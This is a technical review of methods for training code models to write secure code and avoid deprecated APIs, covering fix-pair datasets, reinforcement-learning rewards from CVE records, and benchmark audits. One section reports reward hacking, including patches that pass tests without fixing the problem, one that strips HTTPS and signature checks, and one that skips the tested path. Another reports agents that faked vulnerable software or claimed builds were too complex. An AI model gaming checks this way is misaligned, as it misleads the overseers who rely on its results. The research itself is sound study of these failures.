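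The first part of the loss pushes the model very hard towards the fixed code. The experiment set β to 10 and γ to 5.4. If both versions of the invoice function have 50 tokens, Δ passes the margin only when the log-probabilities of the changed tokens differ by 5.4 × 50 / 10 = 27, which makes the fixed query e²⁷, or about 500 billion, times as probable as the old one. The second part is meant to stop the model from getting worse at everything else as it widens that gap. When the second part was left out, the share of insecure programs fell further, to 8.0%, but the share of ordinary programming problems solved fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. The paper reports that models trained without it tend to write code that is incoherent or can't be parsed, which an analyser may count as secure.

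LPO also handled unfamiliar types of weakness better than SafeCoder had. In one run, the training set excluded every type tested in either of two benchmarks. StarCoder2 then wrote insecure programs 16.6% and 18.5% of the time on those benchmarks, down from 56.3% and 65.8% before any training. The remaining data covered hundreds of types, many of them closely related, so it probably included similar repairs labeled as other types.

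### Real pairs and synthetic pairs

Verified pairs of vulnerable code and its fix are scarce. To build SafeCoder's dataset, He and colleagues started with 145 million GitHub commits and filtered them by keyword and size of change, which left 150,000. CodeQL could analyse the code for about 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes. After removing excess examples of the two most common vulnerability types and cleaning the rest, they had 465 pairs.

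Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev chose SVEN's 803 pairs by hand from existing vulnerability datasets. They excluded commits that weren't security fixes and repairs that made sense in only one project, such as a call to a checking function that exists only in the network tool tcpdump. When they trained on about 19 times as many pairs from the same datasets without this selection, the model wrote less secure code, and its code worked less often.

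Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use real CVE pairs differently in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*. A model normally can't take back a token it has written. Their method, Stream of Revision, gives the model special markers that let it interrupt itself, repeat the faulty code and write a replacement. A simple program makes the substitution before the user sees the result. In the invoice function, the model might write the formatted string, stop, quote it, and replace it with placeholders.

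They took 1,022 pairs from commits that changed one function in one place. They also collected 3,439 pairs under looser rules, and report that unrelated changes in the data made models interrupt themselves too often. They trained only on C and C++ but also tested the method on other languages, and it matched or beat recent methods on a security benchmark from Meta. The training loss covers the whole sequence, so the model is also trained to write the flaw before repairing it, which may be a drawback.

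Language models can produce pairs of vulnerable and repaired code for types of weakness that rarely appear in commits. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet MITRE's description of a weakness with an example, and asked for a vulnerable program and then for repairs. They kept a pair only if CodeQL and SonarQube both detected the flaw in the vulnerable program and neither detected it in the repair. Both tools found the flaw in only 475 of the 1,560 "vulnerable" programs, which led to 856 pairs. Li and colleagues also asked for secure programs directly and kept 15,600, at a total cost of about $224 (1.4 cents each).

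| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Types of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Existing datasets, selected by hand | 803 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | GitHub commits, confirmed by CodeQL | 465 | 23 |
| Stream of Revision (strict set) | CVE fix commits | 1,022 | 105 |
| Secure-Instruct | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 856 | 25 |
| LPO | GPT-4o | 9,987 | 431 |

Synthetic pairs also contain errors. In the LPO experiment, 37.4% of GPT-4o's supposedly secure programs still had a flaw that the analysers found. Showing GPT-4o the analysers' reports and asking for one revision reduced this to 12.7%. StarCoder2 wrote insecure programs 30.7% of the time after training on the unrevised pairs and 11.4% after training on the revised ones. Deleting the remaining faulty pairs made almost no difference. Further revision did not help either, because GPT-4o began to add needless complexity and the trained model solved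 fewer programming problems.

An error rate of 13% therefore did little harm, while 37% did a lot. Functions taken directly from CVE commits can have an even higher error rate, since the audit described earlier found that at least 43% of BigVul's vulnerable labels were wrong. Those errors involve code that may never have been vulnerable, whereas the errors in the synthetic pairs involve fixes that may still contain a flaw.

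The main advantage of real pairs is that they contain mistakes programmers actually made, in functions of realistic length. Functions in the strict set collected by Yang and colleagues average over 1,000 tokens. The synthetic programs in Secure-Instruct are about 50 lines long and can only have flaws that two analysers can detect. Those flaws are unlikely to include one that depends on how another file calls the function.

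### Is the vulnerable half necessary?

Secure-Instruct gives some reason to doubt the value of pairing vulnerable code with its fix. Li and colleagues trained four models on the 856 pairs with SafeCoder's method, and on a similar number of secure programs with ordinary fine-tuning. For CodeLlama-7B, CodeQL judged 64.4% of the generated code secure after training on the pairs and 61.9% after training on the secure programs. The pairs did worse for the other three models: 49.0% against 49.1% for CodeGen2-7B, 61.3% against 62.0% for Mistral-7B, and 63.4% against 66.2% for StarCoder-1B.

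The comparison does not isolate the effect of the vulnerable code, because the secure programs covered more types of weakness and the model trained on pairs also saw a large set of ordinary programming examples. In SafeCoder's ablation, which changed only the loss on vulnerable tokens, including that loss improved the result by 5 points in one model and 12 in the other. LPO's advantage over fine-tuning on secure programs was even larger.

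These results are compatible if the benefit comes mostly from knowing which tokens matter. A secure program alone doesn't show that the placeholders matter more than the variable names. A mask over the tokens changed by the fix already captures much of what the vulnerable version contributes, even if the model never trains on that version directly. If this explanation is right, a good supply of secure programs can make up for missing pairs, especially since secure programs are much easier to produce.

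### Testing function and security together

Most of the results so far come from separate tests of security and ordinary programming, which don't show how often the same piece of code is both secure and working. If a model writes ten invoice functions, of which four work and six are secure, anywhere from none to four could be both. Separate scores are even less informative when the two tests use different tasks, as they did for SVEN, SafeCoder and LPO.

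CWEval is a benchmark that runs tests for both properties on the same program. Li and colleagues report the following shares of programs that were secure and also worked:

| | CodeLlama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| SafeCoder | 7.1% | 11.5% |
| Secure-Instruct, pairs | 22.9% | 17.9% |
| Secure-Instruct, secure programs only | 22.9% | 18.3% |

SafeCoder raised CodeLlama's score from 57.0% to 91.2% in its own evaluation, but here CodeLlama scored slightly lower with SafeCoder training than without it. Secure-Instruct more than doubled CodeLlama's score but raised CodeGen2-7B's by at most 0.1 points. Some of CodeLlama's gain may have come from better general programming ability, because it also solved more HumanEval problems after the training (about 35%, up from 25.5%). Comparison with a control model trained on ordinary programs from GPT-4o and Claude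 would have shown how much of the gain came from that.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited SVEN, SafeCoder and a third method, PromSec. PromSec repeatedly revises the prompt until an analyser finds no more flaws in the answer, rather than training the code model on pairs. On tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark, Tessa and colleagues compared the results of static analysers with those of unit tests that check both function and security. They then reworded the comments in the prompts and repeated the tests. One rewording turned the comments into informal questions, and another reversed their security advice.

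| Share of expected programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL found no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Did not work when run | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Secure and working, according to the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with informal questions | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| The same, with reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 21 times as high as those from the tests. Much of the gap comes from broken code rather than vulnerabilities CodeQL missed. In one of PromSec's answers, the program crashed at once because it called a method that the request object didn't have. In a sense, CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o were all right to judge it secure.

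The abstract describes the 37% to 60% as a share of the "secure" outputs, but in the tables it is a share of all the programs that the models should have written. Even among the programs that ran, only 17% of SVEN's, 8% of SafeCoder's and 33% of PromSec's passed the tests.

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter "consensus" figure for programs that satisfied both analysers, GPT-4o and the tests. With reworded prompts it ranged from 3% to 17%, which they call a collapse, but with the original prompts it was only 7.0% to 15.5%, and in two of the three methods it rose slightly when the security advice was reversed. The figures also can't all be correct. The consensus can't exceed the figure for the tests alone, yet SafeCoder has a consensus of 10.2% and a test figure of 3.0%. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the published consensus is almost identical to the figure for GPT-4o alone. The test results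 in the table are safer to rely on, and they do show a drop after rewording.

The audit's main tables have no results for the same models without security training, so they can't show that the training broke the code. SVEN's CodeGen models were already weak at coding, as their low HumanEval scores show, and would write many broken programs even without that training. The CWEval comparison includes the models without security training, so it is stronger evidence that SafeCoder's reported gain doesn't extend to usable code.

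### Newer models

All the models in the audit were small or old. SafeCoder used CodeLlama-7B, from 2023, and PromSec used GPT-3.5. Stronger models write working code far more often, so broken programs should distort their security scores less.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They used only secure programs, 54 for each of four languages. They then had the models complete ten partly written programs and checked the results for flaws with CodeQL, plus an extra script for Go. The total severity score of the flaws fell by 76% to 83%. The number of programs with any flaw fell less, by 63% to 68%, because many of the remaining flaws were minor.

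That is a large effect for so few examples, but the training data consisted of secure completions of the same ten partly written programs, so a model could score well by memorizing the answers. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle other programs, which is what matters to a user.

The best prompting method had each model write its own security instructions first, which reduced total severity by 53% to 69%. The worst showed the model an insecure example and told it not to write code like that. This reduced total severity by only 8.5% to 34% and sometimes increased the number of flawed programs. An insecure example in the prompt is evidently a poor substitute for training, perhaps because the model tends to continue in the same style.

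Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues also used tests written by GPT-6 Sol to check whether the programs still worked. Many of the revised programs passed about as often as the originals, but some security prompts lowered the pass rate. For example, DeepSeek's pass rate in Go fell from 66.67% to 48.00% when it wrote its own instructions. The study measured security and function separately, so it doesn't show how many programs were both secure and working.

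They tested GPT-5 only with prompts because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it, and it still didn't when they last checked in November 2026. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-5, but they could repeat it on recent open-weight models. They could fine-tune a model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code from one group of projects, test it on another group, and compare it with the model before fine-tuning, using the same tests for function and security.

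## Can vulnerability records supply rewards for reinforcement learning?

Vulnerability records can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Training on them raised the share of past vulnerabilities that at least one model, with 31 billion parameters, could repair in a test set from 45.5% to 57.5%. There is less evidence that such rewards teach a model to write secure new code, partly because the score for new code usually comes from another model and not from a real attack.

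### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of the model's own answers a number, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common method collects n answers to the same request and compares each reward r with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

Training then raises the log-probability of every token in answer i in proportion to Aᵢ, or lowers it if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose a model writes four invoice functions, and the only one that withstands the attack string gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 1/4, so the safe function has A = 3/4 and each of the others has A = −1/4.

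If all four functions get the same reward, every advantage A is zero and the model learns nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward based 60% on functional tests and 40% on a Bandit scan. In the pilot, Bandit found no problems in any program, so its share of the reward was the same for all of them. Rewards are also equal when a task is so hard that every attempt scores zero.

### Analysers, judges and attacks

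A static analyser is the easiest scorer to set up, but *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) argues that it suits reinforcement learning poorly. Each tool covers a fixed list of weaknesses and languages, many need code that compiles, and CodeQL is too slow to score thousands of answers at every training step. *SPLASH* (2026) adds that analysers are good at finding dangerous code but often overlook a missing check, because there is no pattern to match. A file server without a path check could therefore receive the full reward. Missed vulnerabilities matter more in reinforcement learning than in the Semgrep filtering experiment, because the model tries many variants and training reinforces the vulnerable ones that the analyser misses.

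Another language model can judge incomplete code and notice missing checks, but it makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on vulnerability datasets. Across four test sets, it found 81% of the vulnerable functions, and 59% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. On PrimeVul, 50% of the flagged functions were vulnerable, which is no better than flagging at random if half of the test functions were vulnerable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training models to trigger recorded vulnerabilities, and rejects language-model judges for this because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

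The third option is to run the program and attack it, much as Zhang and Chen's agents did to check labels. For memory errors in C, a sanitizer (a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory) shows whether the attack worked. A large C project can crash in dozens of ways, so *MiMo-V2.6* gives a reward only if the type and location of the crash match the recorded vulnerability. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code wherever a repair can be tested, but notes that reliable tests for vulnerabilities are often unavailable.

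### Passing the test without removing the flaw

The simplest way to defeat an attack is to delete the feature it targets. For example, a file server that refuses every request is safe from path traversal. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that such code can look secure while being useless, which is another reason to test security and functionality on the same program.

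A patch can pass its tests and still block only the attack they include. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repair 101 known vulnerabilities while another attacked the repaired programs. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one.

Human developers make the same mistake. The Java library plexus-utils had a path traversal flaw in the code that unpacks archives. The maintainers' 2016 fix accepted a file only if its path began with the destination folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, this check rejects `../escape.txt` but accepts `../target_EVIL/f`, because `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`. The maintainers corrected this in 2025 by adding a path separator to the comparison. A reward based only on the original exploit would have scored the 2016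 fix as fully correct.

Ordinary software tests have similar gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One patch removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a login service. Another looked for the exact path used in the test and skipped it.

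Better models find more of these gaps. Rajan asked two models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22% of 49 benchmark tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. A test that is adequate at the start of training may therefore become inadequate as the model improves.

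*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three safeguards: scoring patches in a separate environment, removing later commits that could reveal the answer, and giving no reward when a model judge found cheating. *PatchBench* (2026) moves old vulnerabilities into recent versions of a project and alters the code so that a memorised patch no longer works. The exploits found in *P2Patch* suggest adding each new exploit to the test as a further safeguard.

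### How CVE-Factory turns a record into a test

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, gave the job of writing tests from CVE records to AI agents based on Claude Code, with a control program that checks the results. It has six stages:

1. An agent reads the record, follows its links and collects the technical details. It stops if the software is proprietary or the source code is missing.
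2. An agent writes a task description in the style of a user's bug report, a reference fix, a test of normal function and a test of the vulnerability.
3. An agent builds the environment in which the software will run. It can't see the tests or the fix, so it can't fake the results they expect.
4. The control program runs both tests on the unpatched software. The function test must pass and the vulnerability test must fail. If they don't, an agent gets up to three attempts to correct the environment.
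5. The control program applies the reference fix, after which both tests must pass.
6. An agent looks for faked components, leaked fixes and tests that only search the source text. The control program then repeats the whole check.

The process took 48 minutes per CVE on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for human experts.

Luo and colleagues first rebuilt 215 tasks from PatchEval, a benchmark security experts made by hand. CVE-Factory's fixes passed the experts' tests in 95% of cases. The experts' fixes passed CVE-Factory's tests in 96%, not counting cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter. Some of that strictness was justified. CVE-Factory's tests caught that the experts' fix for one flaw in `shescape`, a JavaScript library, covered Unix but left Windows vulnerable.

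The agents did much worse on 554 CVEs published between May and December 2025. CVE-Factory reported success on 499, but human reviewers rejected 187 of them (37%). In 94 of the rejected cases, the agents had written an imitation of the vulnerable software, 42 times because the real software was unavailable. Another 51 had tests that only searched the source text, which a model could pass just by changing the text. Of all 554 CVEs, 312 (56%) produced a valid task. The published success rate of 66.2% appears to exclude the 42 cases of unavailable software and 41 failures caused by scripts or the network.

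Many of the bad tasks arose because an early agent wrote that a project was too complex to build and the final checker accepted this excuse. A revised judge, told to ignore such explanations, agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs in a later test.

### What a model learned from the tasks

Luo and colleagues built more than 1,000 training environments, recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working in them, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the recordings. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning because keeping thousands of environments running during training would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that CVE records can supply useful tasks, but it doesn't test them as rewards.

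| Share of tasks solved | LiveCVEBench | PatchEval | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| After 4,000 recordings of general command-line tasks | 21.7% | 14.6% | 27.5% |
| After 3,000 CVE-Factory recordings | 31.1% | 19.8% | 31.3% |
| After 4,000 CVE-Factory recordings | 35.8% | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 32.1% | 48.8% |

LiveCVEBench has 190 tasks from the recent CVEs that passed the human check, and Terminal-Bench tests general command-line work. Training on recordings of general tasks raised LiveCVEBench scores by 16 points, and training on the same number of CVE recordings raised them by 30. About half of the gain from CVE recordings could therefore come from learning to work as an agent. Before training, Qwen3-32B submitted its fixes after 16 steps on average without checking them. Afterwards, it took 58 steps and tested its work.

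### Reinforcement learning on past vulnerabilities

In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) used runnable vulnerabilities as rewards. They trained Gemma-4-31B on 153 vulnerabilities from 59 open-source projects, with a reward based only on whether each repair succeeded. On 200 CVEs from other projects, the model's success rate rose from 45.5% to 57.5% after 384 attempts and to 77.7% after 1,408. On PatchBench, which is harder, it rose from 5.3% to 17.0% after 384 attempts.

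The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B started at 4.8% and had made no significant progress after 3,584 attempts. Nearly all of its attempts received zero reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

Some of the larger model's improvement probably had little to do with security. Before training, 45% of its attempts hit a limit before it submitted a patch, usually because it kept repeating a command. After 384 attempts, that share fell to 35%.

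Lbath and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and having Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite its instructions and tools after reading the logs of its attempts. This raised the larger model to 77.7% after only 190 attempts and the smaller one to 40.8%. The log of a failed attempt can contain details about what went wrong that a reward of zero leaves out. The scorer for this method was also stricter, since it tried variations of the exploit, checked for memory leaks and confirmed that ordinary inputs still worked.

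All these tasks reveal that the code has a flaw, and the model can rerun the exploit until its patch works. The experiments didn't measure whether the model also writes code with fewer flaws when nobody mentions security.

### Rewards for single tokens

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write secure functions, starting from 3,289 PrimeVul functions that covered 14 types of weakness. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the vulnerable code with as few changes as possible and reviewed its own repairs, which Quan and colleagues then checked with CodeQL and by hand in samples. The resulting dataset, PrimeVul+, pairs real flaws with synthetic fixes and has 2,500 tasks. They first fine-tuned the model to detect and repair flaws, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write secure functions.

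Their training method, SRCode, rewards single tokens as well as whole answers, for the same reason that earlier methods used masks on fix pairs. It has a teacher model list the tokens that make the code secure, such as those in a bounds check. The reward for token t is

r(t) = r₀(t) + 0.2·s(t) + g/L

where r₀ comes from an ordinary reward model and s(t) is 1 for a token on the teacher's list and 0 otherwise. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, g is a penalty of up to −0.2, spread over all L tokens. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

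| Training | CWEval, C and C++ (secure and working) | CodeLMSec (secure) | CyberSecEval (secure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning and whole-answer rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning and token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Models trained with token rewards scored 5 to 8 points higher than those trained with whole-answer rewards, which did worse than models with no reinforcement learning. Nearly all the CWEval scores correspond to whole numbers out of 52, so the 7.7-point gap on that test probably reflects a difference of only four tasks. In one of them, the function had to return −1 for an invalid array index. A model trained with whole-answer rewards instead wrote code that shut down the program, which prevents the bad memory access but lets anyone who sends an invalid index stop the service.

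The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is almost 70 times as large as the model it taught. The whole-answer version apparently didn't use this teacher, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's knowledge rather than from scoring individual tokens. Testing a version that uses the teacher's judgment as a single score per answer would separate the two effects. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's understanding of security limits the method.

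The formula can also reward a vulnerable function with many visible checks more than a safe function with few, unless the ordinary reward model makes up the difference. If the teacher lists ten tokens in a vulnerable function, those tokens earn 10 × 0.2 = 2 points in total, while the vulnerability penalty is at most 0.2.

### Security and function in one reward

Wu and colleagues designed their reward so that useless code would lose. They used vulnerability datasets to create 24,000 programming requests that tend to bring out a particular flaw. Writing tests for all of them would have cost too much, so the reward compares each answer with what the model wrote before training:

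r = f + v + l + v·l·(1 + s)

Here f is 1 for correct formatting, and v is 2 if the judge considers the code secure and 0 otherwise. The length term l is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, and falls as low as −2 for bigger changes. The structural similarity between the answer and the original, s, ranges from 0 to 1. A secure answer of normal length with s = 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. A vulnerable answer of normal length scores 2, and a correctly formatted empty one scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. But the model can cut three lines from a ten-line function without reducing l, and that may be enough to remove a risky feature.

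The benefit was modest. Wu and colleagues scored each answer on how well it worked and gave vulnerable answers zero. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score across two benchmarks rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, whereas SafeCoder's training lowered it to 20.2%. Most of the gain came from the benchmark where Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, Qwen's score rose only from 32.9% to 34.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.0% to 18.1%.

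### New languages, projects and weaknesses

None of these studies reports results for weakness types held out of training, but they do report improvement in new languages. SRCode's reinforcement learning focused on C and C++, yet its score on CWEval's Python tasks rose from 45.0% to 54.2%. After training on CVE-Factory recordings in Python, JavaScript and Go, Qwen3-32B solved six C tasks, up from none. The gains Lbath and colleagues found also carried over to new projects.

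A new type of weakness is probably a harder test. A model that has learned to use placeholders in Python can apply the same idea in PHP, but the idea doesn't apply to checking a file path. The available tests also cover types of weakness unevenly. Heap overflows and invalid pointers account for 145 of the 200 CVEs in the main test that Lbath and colleagues used, because a sanitizer can detect them. CVE-Factory also covers injection and path traversal, so researchers could train a model on its tasks, leaving out path traversal, and then try path traversal attacks on the file servers the model writes.

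## Can deprecation notices stop a model from using outdated interfaces?

PyTorch's maintainers have deprecated their least-squares function twice, replacing `torch.gels()` with `torch.lstsq()` and later `torch.lstsq()` with `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. If a curator had built training pairs from the first notice, with `torch.gels()` as the bad example and `torch.lstsq()` as the good one, within two years those pairs would have been training models to write a deprecated call, whereas the repaired invoice query is still as good as when the developer wrote it.

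Deprecation notices can be useful supervision. Researchers used them to train or edit small models, which then wrote far fewer outdated calls, in some cases with little harm to other abilities. But the experiments always counted the old call as a mistake, even though it is correct for a project that still uses an old version of the library. Including notes for the project's version in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as the model follows them.

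### How often models write deprecated calls

The most cited measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who listed the deprecated functions of eight Python libraries by hand. They started with 247 pairs, each a deprecated function and its replacement, from library versions released since January 2019. For 145 pairs, a code search found public code that used the old function and other public code that used the new one, which gave them 9,022 pieces of code with an old call and 19,103 with a new one.

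They cut each piece of code off just before the call, which made 28,125 prompts, and had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen to GPT-3.5, and all are long out of date. Most completions used neither function in the pair, which isn't necessarily wrong, since there are many ways to continue a program. Depending on the model, 9% to 23% of completions used one of the two, and 25% to 38% of those used the deprecated function.

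GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, 37.4%, measured among the 13.2% of its completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement. Only about 5% of all its completions therefore contained the deprecated call. Several later papers incorrectly quote 37.4% as the share of all its API calls that were deprecated.

The surrounding code made a large difference. When the prompt came from code that had used the old function, 70% to 90% of relevant completions used the deprecated function, compared with 9% to 18% when it came from code that had used the new one. In both cases, the models usually chose the same function as the original programmer.

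A prompt seldom gives the date or the library version, but old code tends to differ from new code in its variable names and the other functions it calls. Next-token training teaches a model which names and calls occur together. Suppose one third of the calls in a corpus use the old name. If the code in the prompt is ten times as common around the old name as around the new one, the odds of the old name rise from 1 to 2 to 10 to 2, a probability of 83%. If it is ten times as rare, the odds fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. If it is equally common around both, the model writes the old name a third of the time.

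The overall rate of 25% to 38% therefore depends on the mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues used the contexts their search found, with about twice as many new ones as old ones. With equal numbers, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%. The models may also have seen some of this public code in training, which would make their completions match the original more often.

The high rate in old code isn't clearly a fault, because some of that code presumably belongs to projects that still use the old version. The 9% to 18% rate in current code is a better estimate of how often the models were wrong.

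### Why simple renamings were hardest

The rates also varied by library. They were around 20% or lower for NumPy and scikit-learn, 50% to 70% for PyTorch, and 40% to 100% for Transformers, a library of machine learning models. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the kind of change the maintainers made. PyTorch 1.9, for example, moved many linear algebra functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg`. When a function only moves, the code around it stays the same, so the prompt contains no clue about which name to use.

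They checked this by measuring how many variable and function names the old and new contexts of each library shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. Transformers scored 0.672, pandas 0.193 and PyTorch 0.126, and these three libraries had some of the highest deprecated rates. The other five scored below 0.1 and mostly had lower rates. Seaborn was an exception, with the least overlap but rates of 20% to 60%. However, only three of the 145 pairs came from it.

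The least-squares function's arguments switched order when it moved from `torch.lstsq(B, A)` to `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, where `B` is the right-hand side of the equation. The two calls also return different sets of values. This makes the function a poor example of a move that left the parameters unchanged, which is how Wang and colleagues use it. A tool that changed only the name would usually break the program, and if both matrices had the same shape, the program could produce a wrong answer without any error.

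In *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, He and Xiao (2026) collected 830 pairs of deprecated APIs and their replacements from 33 libraries. They found that most replacements took the same parameters as the function they replaced.

### Notices that don't name a replacement

A curator can't make a training pair from a notice that only marks a function as deprecated. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) examined 219 web APIs. Only 45% named a replacement for every deprecated operation, and a third never named one. The study cites earlier figures of 66.7% for Java and 77.8% for C#, although these may not measure quite the same thing. He and Xiao give no such figure for Python, because they included only notices that named a replacement.

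Even when a change log names a replacement, the information may be hard to find. He and Xiao sampled 165 Python releases and found that only 38 had a section for deprecations. The rest mixed deprecations with other news, so He and Xiao searched for 15 word stems, such as "deprecat" and "instead", which matched over 99% of the relevant entries in the sample.

A program could also guess a missing replacement from nearby code. It would find the right function in the same module for 80% of methods (functions that belong to a class) but only 56% of other functions. It would miss the move from `torch` to `torch.linalg`, for example. Tools that rank candidates by code similarity aren't very dependable either, since He and Xiao found that the correct replacement's rank changed between releases.

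People often ignore the notices too. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) notes that many deprecated functions stay in use for years. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls, so even a newly collected corpus will contain many old calls. Wang and colleagues consider removing them impractical, because every new release would require another round of cleaning and retraining. Tagging each file with a version would have the same drawback for notices that appear after training. Researchers have therefore concentrated on changing the output of models that are already trained.

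### Replacing the call as the model writes

Wang and colleagues proposed ReplaceAPI, which uses a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. If a completion contains the deprecated `torch.lstsq`, a program deletes the name and everything after it, inserts `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and has the model write the rest of the line again, which gives it a chance to put the arguments in the right order.

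They tested it on current code where the models had written the deprecated call. Depending on the model, the corrected completion used the replacement in 85% to 99.6% of cases, but the whole line matched the programmer's in only 31% to 48%. Sometimes the model added text to the inserted name. For example, after the program inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, CodeGen continued with `_meta_graph_def`, which changed the call to a different function.

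ReplaceAPI couldn't be used with GPT-3.5 because it requires control over the model's output partway through a line. A second method adds a comment naming the deprecated function and its replacement, then has the model rewrite the line. This worked in 97% of cases with GPT-3.5 but only 26% with the smallest model. GPT-3.5's rewritten lines matched the programmer's only 20.5% of the time.

The list is easy to keep current. When the maintainers deprecated `torch.lstsq()`, the list's owner would only have had to add one entry and change the one for `torch.gels()`. The method's main drawback is the delay, which a programmer waiting for a suggestion would notice. It has to wait for the whole completion before checking it and may then run the model again. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.8 to 3.3 seconds per completion with ReplaceAPI, compared with 0.9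 to 1.6 seconds with a model that needed no correction.

### Training a model to follow update notes

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) noticed that models often ignored an update note and wrote the call they had learned in training. So in *ReCode* they put the facts about each interface change in the prompt and trained the model to use them.

They collected notes from the release notes of data science libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote a piece of code for each change with the old function and another with the new one, and human experts checked both. This produced about 2,000 examples. In each, the model receives the library's name, the target version, the note and the old code, and it has to write the new code. Training uses reinforcement learning, with 1 point for an answer in the right format and −1 otherwise, plus a reward for the code:

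r = −2 if the code is not valid Python
r = 3.5s − 1.5 if it is

Here s is the similarity between the model's code and the reference, from 0 to 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Wu and colleagues chose this over running tests because the task is to translate working code rather than solve a problem. The graded score also helps with equal rewards, because it still ranks the model's attempts when none of them matches the reference exactly. In a comparison with the same syntax check, the similarity reward raised the test score by 7.4 percentage points, while the exact-match reward raised it by 1.1.

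However, rewarding similarity can give a wrong call a high reward. If the reference is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` and the model writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, the call solves the wrong equation, but only two of the 24 characters differ. The similarity s is therefore about 0.92, and the reward is 1.7 out of a possible 2.

The main test was CodeUpdateArena, a set of 670 programming tasks about updates to 54 functions. Another language model invented the updates, so no model could know them from its training. According to Lin and colleagues, one update gives NumPy's sorting function `argsort` a `reverse` option, which the real function doesn't have. The prompt contains the invented documentation, so the test measures whether a model will follow it.

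| | CodeUpdateArena, first attempt | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| After ReCode | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, untrained | 78.2% | – |

With ReCode, the 7-billion-parameter model matched a reasoning model more than four times its size. ReCode also lowered performance on HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval programming problems, much less than fine-tuning did. It raised the CodeUpdateArena score of a second model, based on DeepSeek-Coder, from 59.1% to 63.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 53.4%.

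Wu and colleagues also tried the PyTorch chain. With the update notes in the prompt, the model replaced `torch.gels()` directly with `torch.linalg.lstsq()`, skipping `torch.lstsq()`. That is a single example, but on 20 questions that each involved several updates, correct first attempts rose from 7 to 12.

### Editing the new function into the model

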